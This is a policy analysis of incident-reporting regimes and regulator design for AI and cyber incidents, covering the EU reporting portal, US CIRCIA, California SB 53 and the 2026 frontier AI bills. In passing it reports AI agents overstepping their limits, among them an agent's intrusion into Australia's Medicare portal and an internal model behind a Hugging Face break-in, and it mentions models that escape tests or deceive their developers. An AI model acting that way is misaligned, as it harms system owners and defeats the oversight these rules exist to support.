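The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* proposal (19 November 2025) would have ENISA build and run a single reporting portal. The proposal covers data and cyber laws and is separate from the AI omnibus. Firms would have to use the portal for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the eIDAS Regulation (on electronic identification and services such as digital signatures) and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (on protecting essential services from physical and other hazards). Reports under rules on cross-border electricity and aviation would be added later. Firms could retrieve their earlier filings and add to them, which would help when a law requires several reports on one incident. The Cyber Resilience Act already has its own ENISA platform, and the new portal might build on that.

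In slides for member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission promised that the portal would bring "no substantive changes to current requirements" and no change to the powers of the authorities that receive reports. Its main argument was that the portal would save firms work. In a survey by the European Cyber Security Organisation, 82% of respondents had to notify more than one authority of an incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission also argued that the burden may discourage firms from reporting at all, and that authorities cannot easily compare the reports they do get.

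The expected savings are small. The Commission assumed that the portal would halve reporting costs, saving the 160,000 firms under NIS2 about €41.5 million a year, or an average of roughly €260 each. Most firms presumably have no serious incident in a given year, so the benefit would go mainly to those that do, when their staff are busiest. The estimate leaves out firms that report only under other laws, but the slides also give no measurement to support the assumed 50% reduction.

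The same package would also change the GDPR itself. Firms would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72. The higher threshold may matter more than the portal because it would remove some reports altogether, while the portal would only change where firms send them. The longer deadline is less helpful for aligning deadlines. The bank's GDPR notice and its fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act are now both due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. With 96 hours, the GDPR notice would be due on Friday, giving the bank another date to track.

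### Six governments against a central portal

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the portal in their *Non paper*, an informal discussion document that the Dutch government published on 6 March 2026. They argued that national channels already work, because firms have come to trust their national CSIRTs over years and a CSIRT can start helping a victim as soon as it receives a report. They added that a European layer would complicate reporting for most firms, which operate in one country or a few, without simplifying it much for the rest. They also warned that a central collection of incident reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers.

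CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, supports the second point. Supervision under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR mostly depends on where a firm is established, so even a firm with customers across the EU usually reports in one country. An EU portal would mainly benefit companies based outside the EU and telecoms providers, which may have to report in several countries. CENTR's members already have close relations with their national authorities, so they would gain little from it.

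But a firm can owe five reports within its own country, because it can have a financial supervisor, a data protection authority and a CSIRT there. The argument about borders is a good reason to prefer national portals to a European one, but not to do without portals.

A portal that doesn't store reports centrally would partly address the worry about a central store. ENISA presented designs to more than 150 participants from member states at a workshop on 4 February 2026, and the Commission concluded that such a portal was possible. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describe the portal as merely a conduit that would leave direct contact with national authorities intact. Attackers could still try to read reports as they pass through. The portal could also break down, so the proposal requires authorities to keep another way of receiving reports.

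The slides also compare costs. ENISA would need about €6 million to build the portal, €500,000 for each additional law and eight staff for maintenance. A national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, the total would be between €4 million and €40 million, with at least 54 staff. The extra cost would be lower because some countries already have platforms. Based on the Commission's estimate of savings, either approach would recover its set-up cost in about a year, so cost alone does not settle the dispute.

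As an alternative, the six governments proposed that ENISA run a public website that tells firms when, where and how to report but collects no reports. On its own, the website would help firms find the right forms, but they would still have to fill in every one. The six also wanted governments to align deadlines, templates and definitions, which would do more for firms than any portal. But they treated this as a later step, and the wording they suggested for the law left existing legislation unchanged.

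### The Council's position

In June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed a compromise. ENISA would run an information point, and countries could set up national entry points if the systems could exchange data. According to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, more than a dozen governments supported this, and Estonia suggested that countries develop common open-source software. The Council expected to agree on the whole package at the end of the month, but *Digital Omnibus*, from the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time.

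The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under it, each member state would have a national entry point for reports under several EU laws, and the EU would have an information point. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the text also includes steps towards a more harmonised notification framework and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) adds that the Council kept the higher GDPR threshold and supported the 96-hour deadline.

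A national portal could give a firm that reports in one country most of the benefits the Commission promised, but a firm that must report in five countries could still face five portals. CENTR prefers national portals but concedes that they would not fix the differing deadlines. *Digital fitness check*, a German industry federation's paper, makes the same complaint about the Commission's portal, because the laws behind it would still differ on which incidents count, when to report them and what to include.

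Parliament had not adopted a position by 10 November. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). CENTR read the draft as keeping the ENISA portal, so Parliament and the Council may have to settle whether to have one portal or 27. Unrelated disputes may also delay the portal. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament.

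EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. If the law took effect then and kept the Commission's 18-month timetable, firms would start using the portal in mid-2029, or at the end of 2029 if tests revealed problems.

### AI reports are outside it

The Commission's list of laws does not include the AI Act, so neither the bank's future Article 73 reports nor the model company's reports to the AI Office would go through the portal. Neither SCL's nor Lewis Silkin's account of the Council's version mentions AI Act reports. Luxembourg's regulator ILR, which supervises most NIS2 sectors there and is also an AI market surveillance authority, objected in March 2026 and asked for the AI Act to be added. Its comments are in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

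The six governments' argument about borders is weakest for AI, because Article 73 of the AI Act requires a separate report in each country where the incident occurred, wherever the firm is based. A European portal would therefore save more work for AI incidents than for most cyber incidents. The Commission estimates that adding the AI Act to the portal would cost about €500,000.

If the law left out the AI Act, a later amendment would have to add it, and until then AI incidents would need a separate route from the new common one. One reason to wait is that the Commission has not finished its guidance on Article 73, so a form built on a draft might need rewriting. But the rules for credit scoring apply from December 2027, well before the portal could open, which leaves time to settle the form first.

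ILR also asked what happens when a report reaches the wrong authority because the firm chose wrongly or someone misconfigured the portal. This is more likely with AI incidents. A bank that sees strange refusals may not know whether the cause is a cyberattack, a data problem or a faulty model, but its answers to the portal's first questions would determine which authority receives the report. A portal that let the first recipient forward a report would be safer than one that relied on the firm to classify the event correctly.

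### The American recommendations of 2023

The US government began with common wording instead of a portal. Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council in 2022 to bring federal agencies' rules closer together, and the Department of Homeland Security published eight recommendations informed by its work in September 2023. They asked agencies, where practicable, to:

- adopt a model definition of a reportable incident;
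- adopt model deadlines and triggers;
- consider letting firms delay public notice when it could endanger critical infrastructure, national security or an investigation;
- adopt a model form or common data elements;
- look for ways to streamline how they receive and share reports, possibly through a single portal;
- accept updates and supplementary reports;
- use common terms;
- improve their contact with firms after a first report.

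Together these cover every row of the earlier table except the decision-maker. They do not bind the agencies, and the department cannot order independent regulators such as the SEC to follow them. GAO reports that, as of May 2026, the department had not reported its progress on them. Individual agencies may have changed their rules anyway, but nobody outside government can easily check.

A presidential memorandum of April 2024 called for the department to plan the harmonisation of cyber rules by April 2025, but that work also stalled when the executive branch paused it during a review of the memorandum. The review was still under way in June 2026, the month the Federal Communications Commission expanded its cybersecurity rules for submarine cables and included a standard for incident reporting. An agency can add its own requirements through ordinary rule-making, but a common definition requires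 many agencies to amend existing rules.

### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

To prevent duplicate reports, the law behind CISA's forthcoming rule exempts a firm from reporting to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to send "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exemption applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports. Until then, the firm must report to both agencies.

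An agreement with the Department of War could spare the 72,000 defence contractors mentioned earlier from filing a second report.

A single report is harder to arrange for banks. Their supervisors' joint rule requires notice within 36 hours, well before CISA's deadline, but it prescribes almost no content, and a phone call can be enough. Such a notice is unlikely to count as substantially similar information. According to GAO, CISA intends to explore options that would let financial firms satisfy both regimes with one report. But if the supervisors required everything CISA wants within 36 hours, banks would have one demanding duty instead of two easy-to-moderate ones. It would be better for banks to give brief notice first and later send one fuller report to both their supervisors and CISA.

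An SEC filing would probably fail both parts of the test, because it describes an incident for investors rather than security specialists, and its reporting period can start much later than CISA's.

The exemption also removes only the report to CISA, so a firm that owes reports to CISA and four other agencies would still have to file four. To file only one, it would need the other agencies to accept the CISA report in place of their own. CISA could arrange this through one agreement with each agency, but the law leaves that choice to the agencies.

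### California's equivalence clause

California's SB 53 takes a similar approach to frontier AI. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, if its incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard instead, and does so, meets California's reporting duty even if California receives no report. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also violates California's law.

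For now, the office has no obvious federal standard to designate. CISA's proposed rule would be a poor candidate because its purpose is to protect infrastructure from cyber incidents. It would capture the theft of model weights earlier than California does, but not a model that deceives its developer. The June 2026 scheme for testing models before release is voluntary and unpublished, and it covers assessment rather than incidents.

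If Congress creates a federal reporting standard, the clause could give developers most of what they want from pre-emption on incident reporting without displacing state law. California would still decide whether the federal standard was good enough, and it would have to withdraw the designation if the standard fell below the required level. But state officials would learn of an incident only if a federal agency told them, so a designation should come with a promise to pass reports on. New York and Illinois would also have to recognise the federal report before a developer could send just one.

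### A shared form and a shared front desk

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE is a common, machine-readable list of items for describing an incident, from the first notice to the final report. Authorities choose how much of it to adopt. It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks, so a bank could use it to describe a credit model that failed without being attacked.

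FIRE does not set a deadline or decide which incidents firms must report, and the Board cannot require any country to use it. British financial regulators took the format into account when they proposed new incident reporting rules in December 2024, but there is little public evidence yet that it has reduced the number of reports firms write. DORA's form is a better test because financial firms across the EU have had to use it since 2025. The Commission also wants future NIS2 and GDPR templates to draw on it.

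A common form can become too long if every authority insists on its own questions. Suppose two authorities each ask 40 questions, and 25 are the same. A combined form reduces the total from 80 answers to 55. But if all 55 were due by the earliest deadline, the firm would have more to do in the first hours than it does now. A short set of shared questions, with each authority's extra questions due later, avoids this.

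Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum deals with overlapping jurisdiction, not duplicate reports. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. In April 2024 they opened a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A firm with a new product could ask a question that involved at least two of the four regulators and receive one informal answer. The regulators published anonymised versions of the answers so that other firms could use them.

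The pilot is evidence that regulators can agree on a joint reply before a product causes trouble. It is weaker evidence that they would agree after an incident, because the answers did not bind them and no fine was at stake. The forum cannot decide cases for its members and does not receive incident reports. The Bank of England's banking supervisors, the medicines regulator and the AI Security Institute are not members, so a bank or a maker of medical AI would still have to consult some of its regulators separately.

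### Reports for help and reports for punishment

Firms have a reason to dislike authorities sharing their reports, even when it saves them work. A bank may tell a CSIRT about an unpatched server so that the CSIRT can help. If the same text goes automatically to a supervisor, the bank has given the supervisor evidence against itself. Its lawyers may then advise it to write less, and the CSIRT will get a worse report.

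Since late 2024, Australia's "limited use" rules have restricted how officials can use information that organisations voluntarily give the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the country's cyber intelligence agency, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Officials may use it to respond to an incident and warn others, but generally not to investigate or penalise the organisation for breaking civil or regulatory rules. A regulator can still demand the same facts under its own powers and act on them, so a firm cannot hide misconduct by reporting it to the cyber centre first.

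In Germany, authorities can use a firm's GDPR breach notice to fine that firm only if it consents. Under NIS2, the act of reporting must not increase a firm's liability, but this rule is less specific about how authorities may use the report's contents.

In American law, the bar on using CISA reports for enforcement does not apply where a regulator expressly lets firms meet its own reporting duty through CISA. Congress had a sensible reason for this exception, because without it a regulator that accepted CISA reports in place of its own could no longer act on information it can use now. But under this exception, CISA reports would lose more of their protection as more regulators accepted them.

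A portal can reduce this conflict by sending each authority only what the law entitles it to. The CSIRT might receive the technical details, and the data protection authority the number of people affected and the kinds of data stolen. The firm would still write everything once. This separation works only if the law also controls later sharing between authorities, since a supervisor could otherwise ask the CSIRT for the rest.

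Limited use is harder to apply to an AI developer whose own model caused the harm. Australia's existing rules are mainly for organisations that suffer a cyber incident, so OpenAI would probably have had little protection when it reported its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. The rules also do not stop officials from using protected information to enforce criminal law. If the government copied that exception into the protection it is exploring for AI incident reports, and the crime it is considering for developers became law, a developer's report could become evidence in a prosecution for the failure it disclosed.

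## When is a new AI body justified?

A shared form or portal can only pass on reports that some law already requires. If no body is responsible for a danger, a government has to give the job to an existing body, merge several bodies or create a new one. A new body tends to add its own reporting forms and disputes over jurisdiction.

### Older tests for public bodies

British governments have used three tests for public bodies since 2010, when ministers reviewed about 900 of them and planned to close or merge many. A body can work at arm's length from ministers if its job requires outside technical expertise, political impartiality, or establishing facts independently. Later Cabinet Office guidance told departments to create new bodies only as a last resort.

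Nearly any AI body would pass the three tests, because nearly every task in the field needs technical expertise. The tests also cover only how separate a body should be from ministers, not whether an existing body with that separation could take on the work.

The OECD's 2014 principles on governing regulators deal more directly with overlap. They call for laws that require regulators to cooperate where their objectives meet. They also call for clear roles, protection from undue influence and regular evaluation of a regulator's performance.

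Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues are more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 law review article. They examine four popular proposals, requiring AI firms to disclose information, register, get a licence or submit to audits. They argue that such proposals often do not fit the harm that prompted them, and that goals everyone supports can conflict once they are written into rules. For instance, an auditor who checks a lending system for racial bias needs data on borrowers' race, which a privacy rule may stop the bank from collecting. Guha and colleagues also ask who in government would coordinate and enforce the new rules, and think that reforms outside AI law would sometimes work better.

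### Six conditions

Taken together with the incidents described earlier, these sources suggest six conditions for a new AI body:

1. Nobody performs the function now.
2. Existing bodies cannot hire people with the necessary skills, or share them.
3. The risk arises before any sector is involved.
4. The work needs an independence that existing bodies lack.
5. A written rule says who leads when several bodies have jurisdiction.
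6. Firms do not have to file a new report where an existing one would do.

A government can justify a new body without meeting all six conditions. It must identify a function that nobody performs and at least one reason (skills, timing or independence) why an existing body could not take it on. The last two conditions apply to any new body, however good the reasons for creating it.

The missing function has to be specific. In June 2026, for example, nobody in Australia was responsible for receiving a developer's notice that its agent had broken into somebody else's computers. A topic such as "AI in banking" is too broad, and several authorities already work on it.

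A weak law is not enough to justify a new body either. In 2025 the AI Legislation Stress Test, run by Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for stronger AI safety policy, asked 64 experts how well Australia would cope with several threats from advanced AI. Most judged the current laws inadequate. Experts who volunteer for such a project are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the size of the majority means little, but the Medicare intrusion a year later suggests that they were right about the gaps. However, parliament can amend an inadequate law and leave an existing regulator to enforce it.

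Part of the case for pooling skills is that a shared team needs fewer specialists. If ten supervisors each had a team of eight to test AI models, but only enough work to keep it busy for a quarter of the year, they would employ 80 specialists between them. A shared team could do the same work with about 20 if requests were spread evenly. It would need more than 20 because all ten supervisors would want answers in the week that a dangerous model appeared, but it could still be much smaller than 80. Such a team could be a new body, but it could also sit inside an existing one and lend out its staff.

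Timing matters because a sector supervisor can act only once firms in its sector use a model. A banking supervisor, for example, cannot act if a model escapes from a test or thieves copy its weights before any bank uses it.

Independence can mean distance from ministers, from developers or from officials whose job is to promote the industry. The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in 2009 that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with their main mission. An agency that also has to attract investment is likely to neglect safety. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in a 1999 model that splitting regulation between two bodies can make capture harder, because each body has less information it could hide on a firm's behalf.

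The need for a rule on who leads is clearest in the United States. In August 2026, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating models and deciding on their release. The letter listed seven candidates: the Commerce Department, CAISI, the NSA, CISA, NIST, the White House's science office and the National Security Council. If senators could not tell who was in charge, a developer with a worrying test result probably could not be sure whom to contact.

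### Four designs

A stand-alone regulator suits developers that have no other supervisor. It has its own powers, a single mission and dedicated staff. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This model is hard to copy for AI because banks, hospitals and police forces all use the technology, so a general AI regulator would share almost every case with another body. A regulator for frontier developers alone would avoid most of that overlap, but it would oversee only a handful of companies, and those companies would be the obvious next employers for its staff.

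*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the White House might set up a variation on this design, a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is funded by industry and polices American stockbrokers. Industry money could pay for better salaries than a government office can offer, but it would also make the watchdog depend on the firms it judged.

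An advisory institute without powers is quicker to set up because it needs no new law. Britain announced its institute in November 2023 and published test results the following May. Companies may also be franker with people who cannot fine them. But such an institute sees only what developers choose to show it, as Britain found in September 2026. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026, would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget. The bill would have made the centre harder to close and let it test far more, but the centre's guidelines would still have been voluntary.

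A coordinating hub leaves each case with the regulator that knows the industry. The hub spreads technical knowledge, looks for patterns across sectors and can help settle who leads. Britain's 2023 white paper, with its common principles for existing regulators, comes close to this design. A hub creates little new overlap because it has no cases of its own. But busy agencies can ignore a hub that cannot give them orders. The forum where American regulators could compare their cyber rules, for example, has been idle since late 2024. A hub also cannot help when none of its members has jurisdiction, as in the Medicare case.

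The remaining design is to expand existing bodies. A banking supervisor that hires ten AI specialists needs no new reporting form, and it can act on what they find. Members of Congress have proposed versions of this. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, with testing by government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

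Biber's argument is the best reason to doubt this approach. AI would be a side task for the Department of Energy, and the first to suffer when money is short. Scarce specialists would also be spread thinly across many agencies. No agency would be responsible for a danger that starts in a developer's laboratory unless the law also gave one of them authority over developers.

### Two mergers and what they left behind

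Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in October 2016, was formed almost entirely from existing bodies and received no power to regulate. A month before it opened, the National Audit Office had counted at least 12 teams or organisations at the centre of government with a role in protecting information. The new centre absorbed four of the main sources of expertise: CESG, the information security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ; the Centre for Cyber Assessment; CERT-UK, the national incident team; and the cyber work of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure.

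The centre did well at tasks it could carry out by itself. In 2018 its technical director, Ian Levy, reported that Britain's share of the world's phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords) had fallen from over 5% to about 3% since mid-2016. The centre had begun getting such sites removed in bulk. The fall is large, although the centre measured it itself and GCHQ might have done the same work without a merger.

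Creating the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did less for organisations that needed to know whom to call. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded payment, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Audit Office found that it was not clear at first who should lead the response, because the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyber attack. Local organisations reported the attack to different places, including the police. The centre had existed for seven months, but the hospitals lacked a reporting rule they knew and had practised.

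The merger also left most reporting duties unchanged. Since 2018 operators of essential services have had to report serious incidents to their sector regulators, and any firm that loses personal data may have to notify the Information Commissioner. To manage the remaining overlap, the centre agreed in 2023 not to pass on what a firm had told it in confidence unless the firm consented, and the Commissioner agreed to consider lower fines for firms that worked with the centre.

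The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was a more ambitious merger because it combined legal powers as well as expertise. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened in July 2011. It took over consumer protection duties from seven agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and the Federal Trade Commission.

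For lenders, the clearest gain from the creation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was in mortgage paperwork. For more than 30 years they had given borrowers two overlapping sets of documents, one under a law that the Federal Reserve administered and the other under a law that the housing department administered. In 1996 Congress told the two agencies to simplify and combine the documents, but they failed to. The bureau inherited both laws, along with an instruction from Congress to combine the forms, and in October 2015 it replaced four forms with two. This is good evidence that putting rules under one agency can remove duplication that years of coordination have not.

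Congress deliberately left considerable overlap between the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and existing regulators. The bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with consumer law, while another regulator examines them for financial soundness. Smaller banks still answer to their ordinary supervisors on consumer law. The bureau also shares authority over many non-bank lenders with the Federal Trade Commission. In 2016, after Wells Fargo staff opened accounts that customers never asked for, the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the bureau, $35 million to the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles.

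The law requires the examiners to coordinate their examinations and share draft reports. A large bank that receives conflicting findings can ask for a joint statement, due within 30 days, and can then appeal to a panel. The EU's AI omnibus has no comparable procedure for the ECB and the national AI authorities.

Merging regulators' powers into one body also makes it easier for one official to halt the work. In February 2025 Russell Vought, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told staff to stop nearly all their work. Before 2011, seven agencies shared the bureau's powers, and no single official could have stopped work at all of them. The Federal Trade Commission and the states kept their own powers, so the overlap that Congress had left became more valuable.

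AI regulation has fewer existing functions to merge than banking regulation did, because most of its functions are new. A government can therefore create one form from the start instead of spending 30 years trying to combine two without success. The main exception is American control over model releases, which the NSA, the White House and two parts of the Commerce Department now share.

### Britain, the EU and Australia

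The case for the British institute was strong when the government founded it. No public body in the country tested frontier models, few could have hired people to do it, and the dangers came from models that no sector had yet adopted. The institute also requires no reports from anyone. But it is not very independent. It sits inside a government department, close to ministers, and tests models only with developers' consent, so it is poorly placed to establish a fact that a developer wants to hide.

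The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre both work on AI-assisted hacking, though on paper the centre leads as the technical authority. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would probably help the institute more than powers to fine companies. It would address the loss of access in September 2026 without giving developers a new reason to withhold information.

The EU AI Office is easy to justify for general-purpose models. One model can be used in products in every sector and every member state, and without the Office, 27 national authorities might each have needed staff who could evaluate the same few models. The Office's independence is more doubtful, because it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI.

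The Office's newer powers over finished AI systems are harder to defend, because national authorities already existed to supervise them. Letting one body examine both a tool and its underlying model makes some sense when the same company made both. But it also means that, as described earlier, a Spanish bank's supervisor may wait four months to learn whether the Office will act. The Office also fails the condition on reports for now, because its incident reports would stay outside the EU's proposed single entry point.

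Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing regulators and a new advisory institute. But in November 2026, after the review that followed the Medicare intrusion, the government promised a regulator for frontier AI companies. No Australian body is responsible for enforcing duties on those companies, and no sector supervisor oversaw the test in which the intrusion began. The government can therefore show a gap and explain why its existing regulators did not fill it.

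The case for a separate organisation is less clear in Australia. The country has no frontier developer of its own and presumably few specialists, so a regulator that recruited its own testers would largely compete with the AI Safety Institute for them. The regulator could instead use the institute's testers and hire only investigators and lawyers. One advantage of keeping the two bodies separate is that developers could still talk to the institute without talking to their enforcer.

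The planned bill also has to specify whether reporting an incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre counts as reporting it to the regulator. If it doesn't, a company whose agent breaks into a government website will have to report the incident twice, perhaps by different deadlines. And because the companies are foreign, the regulator's fines will only matter to those that want to keep sales or staff in Australia.

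### The American bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had produced by early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals, and the only one with a detailed text that has been public for months. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal partner, and had not released the full revised text ten days later. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft dated 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed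 a day later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (July text) | A new regulator in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce, with wide powers for CAISI |
| Who checks models | Private organisations that the government licenses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
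| Main powers | Collect incident reports; license the private checkers; suspend a model in an emergency | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | Set safety standards; block releases; limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Existing agencies | No other federal body could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Turns the administration's informal control of releases into a legal one | Turns CAISI from an adviser into an enforcer |
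| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

The July version of FRONTIER would close several reporting gaps in state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a critical safety incident to include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. Three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The developer in the earlier example would have had to report the stolen weights within 72 hours, and probably the runaway agent too.

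Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also reduce duplicate reporting. A developer would report to the Under Secretary, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same report, so one filing could serve all 50 states. But once CISA's rule is in force, a theft of model weights could still require a second report to CISA on the same 72-hour deadline, unless the two offices signed the kind of agreement that CISA's law allows.

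The July text allows a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million. Under the three state laws combined, it would owe about $3 million for a first violation.

Of the three bills, FRONTIER also has the most explicit rule on who leads, at least in its July form. Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if any other official, including the President, tried to do so. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a hearing and review by a federal court in Washington. A procedure that companies can read in advance would thus replace the improvised controls of June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models. But the rule covers only action taken wholly or substantially because of imminent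 catastrophic risk, so an official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still use export controls.

The new office would have little independence. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official before issuing an emergency order, but could ignore the advice. The largest developers would choose and retain the private organisations that do most of the checking on them. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest through government licences, reports that go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and a yearly GAO review of whether the checkers are independent of the industry.

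The office's coverage could also shrink. The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, and its summary describes a power for the Under Secretary to raise that threshold but none to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the office might need Congress's permission to cover those models.

SAFE AI would fill more gaps than the other two. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal. Unlike any existing agency, CAISI could also enforce limits on the growth of models' capabilities and require companies to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

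The bill would also strain CAISI, because putting government testers inside every frontier developer would take far more people than a $10 million budget can pay for. Companies that now cooperate voluntarily would be dealing with an enforcer. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once. To get results sooner, the government could expand CAISI's testing immediately and add the legal powers later.

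MONITOR has the simplest answer to the question of who decides, because a model would need approval before release. Its case on the first condition is unusual because the executive branch already does something similar, as Anthropic and OpenAI discovered in the summer, but without a public rule or a clear right of appeal. Licensing by law would be better than this informal arrangement. Whether it would be better than emergency powers alone depends on how often the regulator would wrongly hold back a safe model, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

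All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary replaced this with what it calls "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but keeps more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SAFE AI is similar, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

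Industry groups would prefer one rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association's economist assumed would happen. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about the three that apply to frontier developers.

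A federal floor might still remove some duplicate reporting. California's 15-day deadline and its rule that stolen weights must be reported only if the theft causes injury are both weaker than the July text of FRONTIER, so the floor could override them. New York and Illinois already have a 72-hour deadline but use California's narrower definition. Much depends on who compares the laws and whether a duty to report directly to a state office counts as extra protection in itself. If it does, a developer would have to report to both the federal government and each of the states. Congress could avoid this dispute by providing that a federal report satisfies any state duty to report the same incident, as long as the state receives a copy.

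None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and every bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Congress also has trouble with overlapping jurisdiction. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A single AI committee could handle such a package. But in November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions,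 according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Freeman and Rossi's account of committees that want a share of any new authority would predict this rivalry, which may also decide which department gets the new regulator.
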